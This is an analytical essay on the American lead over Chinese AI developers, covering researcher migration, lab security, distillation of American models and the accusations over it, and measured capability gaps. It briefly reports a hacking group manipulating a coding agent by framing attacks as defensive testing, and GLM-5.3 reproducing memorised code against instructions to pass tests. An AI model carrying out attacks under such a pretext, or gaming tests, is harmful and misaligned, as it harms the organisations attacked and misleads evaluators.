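In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether he could tell colleagues about Google's intranet, and whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge wasn't once a person had left the job. He was wrong about the law, since a former employee can still be bound to keep trade secrets, but secrecy is harder to enforce for what people remember than for documents. A company can search a laptop for files, but it can't easily tell whether an engineer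 in Beijing made a good decision from general experience or from remembering a particular failed experiment.

Some senior AI researchers have left American companies for Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google after 17 years to run AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025. Later that year Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Each brought more tacit knowledge than Ding's 14,000 pages of notes could contain, and their new employers had the chips and engineers that Ding's company, Zhisuan, lacked. If American know-how reaches China through people, I expect these legal moves to matter more than cases like Ding's, though nobody has measured how many months either kind saves Chinese companies.

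China can also develop AI without hiring people from American companies. In 2025, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 people behind DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never left China to study or work. Stopping all staff moves from American companies would not have affected that group.

More AI researchers move from China to the United States than the other way. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 per cent of the researchers who wrote the best papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 took their first degree in China, compared with 18 per cent in the United States. Among those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had a Chinese first degree and 37 per cent an American one. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions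 in 2025.

Some supporters of tighter security would keep Chinese nationals away from sensitive work. Suppose American developers lost all their researchers with Chinese first degrees, and research slowed by only 19 per cent, half the percentage fall in the number of top researchers. A year's work would then take almost 15 months. Two years' work would take nearly six months longer than before, which is about the whole American lead. The lead could shrink by less than this, because not everyone with a Chinese first degree is a Chinese national and a company could restrict only its few most sensitive projects. It could also shrink by more, since some of the people excluded would go to work for Chinese developers.

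The United States has previously made the mistake of treating scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. Qian Xuesen, an aerospace engineer educated in America, left for China in the 1950s, when the American government suspected many people of communist sympathies. He then helped develop China's first satellite and its intercontinental ballistic missiles. The first Trump administration's China Initiative led to prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022.

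A company can also lose staff because of how it talks about China. In 2025 a Chinese researcher left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and said one of his main reasons was that Anthropic had described China as an adversary. He stayed at an American company, but the next person to leave may not. Lohn wants much stronger protection against theft, but also more visas and a friendlier climate for foreign researchers.

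### How well companies protect themselves

The leading companies have described some of their defences, but not in enough detail for an outsider to place them on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other thieves, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, which roughly matches RAND's SL3. Google's safety framework of the same year recommended SL4 across the industry for developers whose AI could fully automate AI research, but did not claim that Google had reached that level. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun limiting which staff could see its most important projects and blocking unapproved outgoing internet connections.

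Independent assessment of AI companies' security has barely begun. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what AI security most needs. The leaders asked for standards for testing defences against top-level attackers, protocols for auditing AI companies, and tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights, among other things, which suggests that these are still lacking. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring and would profit if developers followed the paper's advice. RAND told its reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias.

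The priority ranked most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can handle state attackers alone. They want the government to share classified warnings, help vet staff and pay for protection that a company couldn't justify commercially. Aschenbrenner argues for common rules for much the same reason.

No one can reliably estimate the price of SL5, because no company is known to have built it. Slower research may matter more than the money. Even moving all the companies' Slack conversations to a more secure system would take engineers' time and make it harder for researchers to ask each other questions. Sealed projects would slow research further.

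Lohn says that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier AI, contain only general requirements for reporting incidents and defending against hackers. He suggests specific federal rules for companies with large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue. If Congress won't pass them, he thinks the federal cybersecurity agency CISA might be able to issue orders, as another agency did for pipelines and railways. However, layoffs have left CISA short of staff. He also suggests that Congress require proof of good security before helping AI companies with energy, water or building permits.

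AI companies can tighten security without starting at SL5. Google could have made Ding's theft much harder by letting fewer people open the files and by checking large uploads to personal accounts, and neither measure would have slowed its researchers much. Such measures are worth taking even if they add only a few weeks to the lead. Requiring researchers to live on site and work in sealed compartments would have to add months to the lead to justify the lost research time.

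## Copying AI models through their answers

A company that guards its weights perfectly still sells its model's answers. American officials now describe distillation, or training another model on those answers, as the main way Chinese companies keep up.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants to train a new model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. It prepares a large set of questions, such as programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it. It throws out the bad answers, which is easy for code because it can run each program and see whether it works. Then it trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this number as small as possible:

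*loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]*

Here *x* is the question, the *y*s are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing everything before it. A token the student gave a 90 per cent chance adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave a 1 per cent chance adds about 4.6, so training mostly changes the student's predictions where it would have written something else.

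Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described a more informative version in 2015, in which the student model is trained on the probability the teacher model assigned to every possible answer. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the words it produced, so a competitor learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

A teacher model can also write practice problems or grade the student model's attempts. The student then learns by trial and error and could become better than the teacher, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

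Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor breaks their terms of use by distilling their models through accounts under false names.

### What a student learns

Early experiments made distillation look better than it was. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models barely improved on tests of knowledge and skill, except at tasks the training answers had covered. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

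Reasoning transfers better, because a written solution shows every step. In s1, an early 2025 experiment, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere took an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 27 to 50 per cent. It probably improved this much because it already had most of the necessary skill from its earlier training and needed only examples of how to use it. A weaker base model would have gained much less.

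A follower therefore still has to pay for pre-training. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained about in February 2026 averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent as many. But 16 million exchanges is a lot for post-training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach R1's skills to smaller models.

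Even the American government doesn't claim that distillation produces a full copy. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* quotes a State Department cable from April 2026, which said that distilled models seem comparable on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system".

### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

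| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic says it traced the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
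| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic caught MiniMax copying Claude while MiniMax was still training its model. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic hasn't published the underlying logs, and it would benefit from action against the three labs it accuses. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. But Google and OpenAI have made similar complaints. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models,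 according to Just Security. All three American companies are unlikely to have mistaken ordinary customers for competitors, so some Chinese developers have probably distilled American models on a large scale.

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models (quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*). He promised to share intelligence with American companies and to look for ways to punish those responsible. He named no Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*.

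*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It lists which American models each company used and some of the skills it sought.

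The advisory doesn't quantify its most important claims. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But billions of tokens is a small amount compared with what pre-training requires, and even a large campaign can make only a modest difference. Its summary also says that distillation leads to "significantly shorter AI development timelines" but not how much shorter, which one would need to know to work out how distillation affects the American lead.

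China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

### Did DeepSeek copy R1 or rediscover it?

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI soon said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)).

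DeepSeek's own account is in a paper it posted with the model and later published in *Nature*. It describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without examples from any teacher. DeepSeek gave its base model problems in mathematics and code, had it write a batch of answers to each, and used a program to check them. Each answer then received a score:

*score = (its reward − the batch's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the batch's rewards*

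Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If 4 out of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores about +3.9, so rare successes on hard problems count for more. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

Other groups soon found that DeepSeek's method worked. A Berkeley team reproduced the effect on a simple number puzzle for less than $30. Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University got a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model to 50 per cent on AIME, slightly better than the 47 per cent DeepSeek had reported for the same model. Some of these gains may have come from skills the Alibaba models already had, since a related model later improved at mathematics even when researchers rewarded its answers at random. Still, the method would probably not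 have worked for other groups if DeepSeek had made it up to hide copying.

The replications don't show where DeepSeek got the idea, but there is other evidence. OpenAI showed customers only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have collected the full version. In January 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who as a competitor had no reason to be generous, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

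The advisory is weaker on this point than it looks. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's first release in January 2025, so DeepSeek couldn't have used them to train that version. The list may refer to the new versions of both models that DeepSeek released later that year.

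DeepSeek may still have trained on some answers from American models. In material published with the *Nature* version, it said that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't added any on purpose. It also trained the released version of R1 on a few thousand worked examples before reinforcement learning, and those could have included another model's reasoning.

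DeepSeek most likely rediscovered the method and may have copied some of the data. Knowing that o1 worked probably helped a good deal. The press reported on the OpenAI project that led to o1 as early as November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released anything from it. Chinese developers didn't match o1 in that time, but DeepSeek did within four months of the release. This is one case, and DeepSeek may have started well before the release, but it suggests that releasing a product can reveal more than months of rumours do.

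### Kimi K3 and the companies' letter

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 17 July 2026 and said it came close to Fable, Anthropic's frontier model. Five days later Kratsios said the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training. The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded".

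Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was examining whether Chinese models contained stolen American intellectual property, and that it would consider sanctions. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two models came out so close together.

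Their doubt is reasonable. Anthropic released Fable only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. The American government withdrew Fable for security reasons about a month before the announcement, so Moonshot may have had very little time to collect answers. Pre-training a model as large as K3 takes much longer than five weeks, so Moonshot must have been well into it before Fable's release. Fable's answers could at most have improved the last stage of training.

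That could still have been useful, as the s1 experiment suggests. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic accused it in February of using. So Kratsios could be right that Moonshot distilled Fable even if K3 owes most of its ability to other things. If he is also right about the chips, they may have mattered more than the answers.

Moonshot later released K3's weights, which let others study how the model behaves but can't establish whose answers it learned from. Even a model that writes like Claude, or says it is Claude, may have learned to do so from text that Claude's users posted online.

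The accusation led to talk of restricting Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and much of the American technology industry objected. In a joint letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others asked policymakers not to "conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation" (quoted in Thorbecke, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*). NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* points out that the letter mentions neither Moonshot nor China. In a separate letter, 179 start-ups and founders opposed a ban on foreign models.

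Clubic's *Microsoft défend l'IA open-weight au moment où Washington envisage de nouvelles restrictions* notes that some signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, and both do better when many companies run open models. Anthropic, which earns its money from a closed model, didn't sign.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter, although both had complained about distillation in February. Their positions are compatible because the signatories asked for narrow rules against unauthorised use and opposed general limits on distillation. American developers need that distinction too. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

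### How much time it saves

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains one of the few direct comparisons between distilling a skill and developing it. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model on R1's answers, and it scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics exam. The same model scored 47 per cent when trained with reinforcement learning alone, which needed much more compute.

Six weeks after DeepSeek released the distilled model, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that scored 79.5 per cent. Alibaba credited the model's performance mainly to reinforcement learning. As a rough estimate, the advantage of distillation for this skill and size of model lasted only about six weeks. Alibaba had been working on reasoning for months, and it may have used other models' answers too, so a less prepared company would probably have gained more from distillation.

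The comparison also favors distillation because R1 was about 20 times the size of its student, and a Chinese company building a frontier model has no teacher that far ahead of it. Researchers at Apple led by Dan Busbridge found in 2025 that when a good teacher already exists, distillation trains a student with less compute than ordinary training, but ordinary training does as well when there is enough compute. They gave the student the teacher's full probabilities, which a competitor seldom gets. If the same holds for commercial models, distillation helps followers with few chips the most, and Chinese developers would depend on it less if they could get more chips.

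In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), Representative Pat Harrigan argues that Chinese companies trail on purpose. He says they can stay 6 to 12 months behind, copy American models for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, and overtake when American investors lose patience. He gave no source for the percentages. Buying the answers costs far less than 5 to 10 per cent. If the 16 million exchanges came to 16 billion tokens, they would have cost about $240,000 at $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's usual price for the output of its mid-range model. Coding sessions are long, so the real bill may have been several times higher. Most of a follower's costs are chips and staff, which it needs with or without distillation.

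His plan for overtaking would also be hard to carry out. Like East German industry, a company that relied on copying would probably do less research of its own, and so get less practice at finding new methods. DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests that at least some Chinese developers do get that practice.

### What it would cost to stop

In the delay model, distillation is a leak that starts the day an AI model is released, however well the company guards its weights. A follower can start collecting answers as quickly as MiniMax did, and its delay depends mostly on how long it takes to train on those answers.

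A company can make copying harder by looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says there is a distinctive pattern in which thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill come from many accounts. The FBI and the other agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful for training.

Detection mistakes would hurt honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent accounts used for distillation. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would flag 21,600 distillers and about 50,000 honest customers. If the company secretly gave every flagged account worse answers, an honest programmer could end up with faulty code and not know why. The company could check only its heaviest users, but they are its most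 valuable customers.

Stricter identity checks would put off some new customers. Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to distill, but it also makes the model's answers harder for users to check. The surest protection is to keep the best model off the market, but then the company earns nothing from it directly. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China, but resellers got around that ban.

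Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese developers have bought records of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. These developers don't need accounts of their own, and an AI company can't easily detect the practice because the questions come from real customers.

Partial measures could still be worthwhile, because a follower that has to pay more, wait longer and throw out doctored answers gets less from each month of distillation. MiniMax could collect 13 million exchanges partly because Anthropic took some time to notice. Nobody has shown how much these measures would extend the lead. If the Alibaba comparison is representative, the gain may be weeks for skills that followers are already close to developing themselves.

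### What Congress has done

American law doesn't clearly address distillation. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against large, state-backed campaigns. It is hard for a company to claim that an answer is a trade secret after selling it to a customer. The company can sue for breach of its terms of use, but an American judgment is difficult to enforce in China.

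The main proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. It would order an assessment of "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and create a public list of attackers, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The government could then sanction the attackers or add them to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

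In June Huizenga drafted similar provisions as an amendment to a larger bill. The amendment distinguishes model extraction attacks from legitimate research on closed models (House Rules Committee, 2026). The definition matters because a researcher testing a model for safety may send it thousands of similar questions, as an attacker would.

On 22 October Harrigan and Representative George Whitesides introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST, the American standards institute, work with companies to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for the standards. AI is moving so fast that the standards could easily arrive after the models they were meant to protect are out of date.

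Neither bill seems close to becoming law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill and the government to put the accused Chinese companies on the Entity List. Lawmakers were then trying to add technology provisions to the annual defence bill, but the ones described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern chip exports. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

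Sanctions would punish distillation after it had happened. They might deter Alibaba, which does a lot of business abroad, more than a start-up that gives its models away. A company on the Entity List would also find it harder to get American chips legally, and losing those chips could set it back more than losing Claude's answers.

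## The measured gap between American and Chinese models

If security, sanctions or limits on distillation work, Chinese models should take longer to match American ones. Several organisations measure that delay, and their estimates for 2026 range from about four to eight months. They use different tests and must choose how to convert test scores into months.

### How test scores become months

From 2023 to December 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch combines scores on many tests into its Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. It never fell below four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May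 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

New models come out every few weeks or months and rarely have equal scores, so the measured lag depends on which American model one counts from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 describes counting from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, the one that scores just below it, or a trend line. The table applies all three methods to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index.

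| Counting from | Its score | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), just above it | 153.5 | 5 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025), just below it | 150.0 | More than 8 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model that day, using the trend | 157.7 | 5 months |

The trend comes from Epoch AI's finding that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared:

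*lag = (157.7 − 151.6) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 5 months*

Epoch measures the gap from the model that scores just above the Chinese one, so its figure tends to be low on the day the Chinese model is released. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, covers more than nine months of progress at 14 points a year, although some of that uncertainty probably affects American models in the same way.

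*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the same index to compare closed models with open-weight ones, the best of which come mostly from China. Since January 2026 the open models had been four months behind on average, compared with three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. The average difference in score was 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimated lag can therefore differ by about four months depending on the method, which is as much as China gained by stealing a model in the AI 2027 scenario.

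Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in test scores rather than time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. Raising scores by 2.7 per cent might take a year of progress on an easy test but a few weeks on a hard one.

### Estimates for 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher solves about 91 per cent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses this scale to find which American models perform most like a new model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

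Other estimates cover only hacking, which governments worry about most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports NIST's estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

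| Source | Date | What it measures | Models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | General ability | Best Chinese model on each day since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | Spring 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability; hacking | GLM-5.2 | 6; 4 |
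| AISI, in The Decoder | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Late 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | Late 2026 | Apparently hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Dozens of tests | Best Chinese models | 6.5 |

Half a year is a fair summary, but the estimates differ even for a single model. NIST and Barry differ by two or three months on GLM-5.3. AISI found GLM-5.2 to be four months behind on the short tasks and about seven months behind on the simulated networks. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer scenarios and a model capable of hacking can still fail there by losing track of a long plan.

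It's also hard to say whether the gap is growing. AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind in hacking for most of 2025, so that gap has since narrowed. Epoch found that the gap in general ability had grown slightly. In the spring, CAISI said the American lead was widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, but CAISI's next report, on GLM-5.2, put the lag two months shorter.

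### What the tests miss

These estimates count from the day a model comes out, and American companies often have better models that outsiders can't test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, Z.ai is further behind in what it can build than the gap between public releases suggests, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. What matters most for research is when a company gets a model working, while customers and armed forces are affected mainly by when they can use it.

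Chinese models also tend to trail American ones by more on tests they can't have seen. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models in coding, but CAISI found it clearly weaker than an older Claude model on this test. The gap may be smaller on public tests because Chinese models have seen the questions, or because some of those tests are now too easy to separate good models.

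Familiarity with the code seems to help GLM-5.3. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though the security company Irregular had told it not to, which let it reach the right answer without solving the problem.

Other problems with the tests may make the American lead look larger than it is in practice. AISI didn't tune its tests for open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. Testers often switch off the safeguards on American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers get less help with hacking than the scores suggest. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also cheaper than a small OpenAI model of similar ability in five of seven tests, and many businesses would accept a model six months behind the best if it had a lower price.

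### What the gap consists of

The best-measured difference between the two countries is in computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China has narrowed the gap in usable computing power to roughly 16 times, mostly by using American chips. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the limits in the export rules. They also legally rent the best chips in other countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore. American chips will probably supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

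To explain the lag, the newsletter cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. The lag expected from compute alone is 13 months, and half of that is 6.5 months, which matches the observed lag.

The sum leaves nothing to be explained by talent, published research, Chinese inventions or stolen secrets, all of which must have some effect. Those effects may cancel out, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

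Compute for a single training run is a poor guide to a model's score. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for the March 2025 version of V3. Grok 3 scored 138.7 and V3 scored 136.5, a difference of about two months on the trend. If each doubling of compute gave a three-month lead, xAI should have been well over a year ahead. The French company Mistral can buy American chips freely, yet its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored only 134.9. DeepSeek evidently had an advantage that the other two lacked, but we can't tell from the scores whether it was better methods, better staff or answers from American models to train on.

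It is also unclear how Z.ai improved GLM-5.3. Within two months, the company more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting software flaws. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training. Z.ai could have achieved this by inventing a method, buying practice problems, or using answers from an American model.

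The available data amount to one lag and at least four possible causes. With invented numbers, these two accounts fit equally well:

| Effect on China's lag, in months | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute | +13 | +7 |
| American secrets that China lacks | 0 | +5 |
| Chinese talent and inventions | 0 | −3 |
| Distillation | −6.5 | −2.5 |
| **Total** | **6.5** | **6.5** |

Secrecy already adds five months to the gap in Account B and nothing in Account A. Finding out which account is closer to the truth would require changing one cause while keeping the others the same.

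### Withholding Claude Mythos

Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market because of the model's skill at hacking. It gave access only to chosen organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, which no company under Chinese control could join. According to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the first partners used the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April.

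Chinese developers therefore couldn't collect Mythos's answers the way they could with a model sold to the public. If collecting such answers is the main reason they keep up, Mythos should have stayed ahead for longer than usual.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have kept Chinese labs further behind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about four months after Mythos Preview, and held back the weights for two more weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. Even counting from March, when Anthropic's partners first had the model, Z.ai took only five or six months to get this close, which is within AISI's range of four to seven months for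 models that anyone could buy.

So there is no sign that withholding Mythos slowed China down, but this is a weak test for several reasons.

Chinese developers had other models to learn from. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and CAISI found that it solved 71 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 66 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Fable in June. The public versions of these models restrict help with hacking, but Chinese developers can still learn from how they code and reason. If every leading American company had withheld its best models, the delay might have been longer.

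The announcement also revealed that such a model was possible. According to Mosk, Anthropic said it hadn't trained Mythos specifically to hack, and that the skill came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Z.ai similarly says that cyber capability developed faster than it expected as it did more post-training. If both companies are right, there was no special hacking method to keep secret, and anyone improving a coding model would have reached this point.

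If Anthropic made 100 attempts with each model, the margin of error on the difference between 12 and 14 per cent would be about nine percentage points, so either model could be well ahead. The Reuters article in The Straits Times also doesn't specify which version of Mythos Anthropic used, and Anthropic had a stronger version, Mythos 5, by June.

The difference is bigger on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an attack. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on that test and Mythos 5 scored 78. At finding flaws, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead, by 84.5 to 83.8 per cent. CAISI had measured 57 per cent for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though its set-up may have differed from Z.ai's. Most likely, Z.ai had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, the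 April model, while Anthropic had moved on to a better one.

Irregular's tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 is some way behind the best models. It completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of the 10 in a similar but not identical set.

Another purpose of withholding a model is to stop hackers from using the American original. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations in 2025. The group told the agent that the work was defensive testing and let it carry out 80 to 90 per cent of it. The group could use the model as a customer, so it didn't need a Chinese copy.

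### How defenders used the time

Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair software before attackers had a comparable model. Mosk used public records of software flaws to test whether it worked. When a company or researcher discloses a flaw, it usually gets a standard identifier, and the record shows which company's product it affects. Two catalogues list the flaws that attackers are known to have used.

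The study compares 13 large American organisations in the programme, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese companies that couldn't join. Chinese companies make a useful comparison group because they stayed outside the programme the whole time, whereas other foreign companies may have gained access when Anthropic expanded it in June. The data run from October 2025 to September 2026. In simplified form, the main calculation is:

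*log(1 + flaws disclosed) = firm's usual level + month's usual level + β × access to Mythos*

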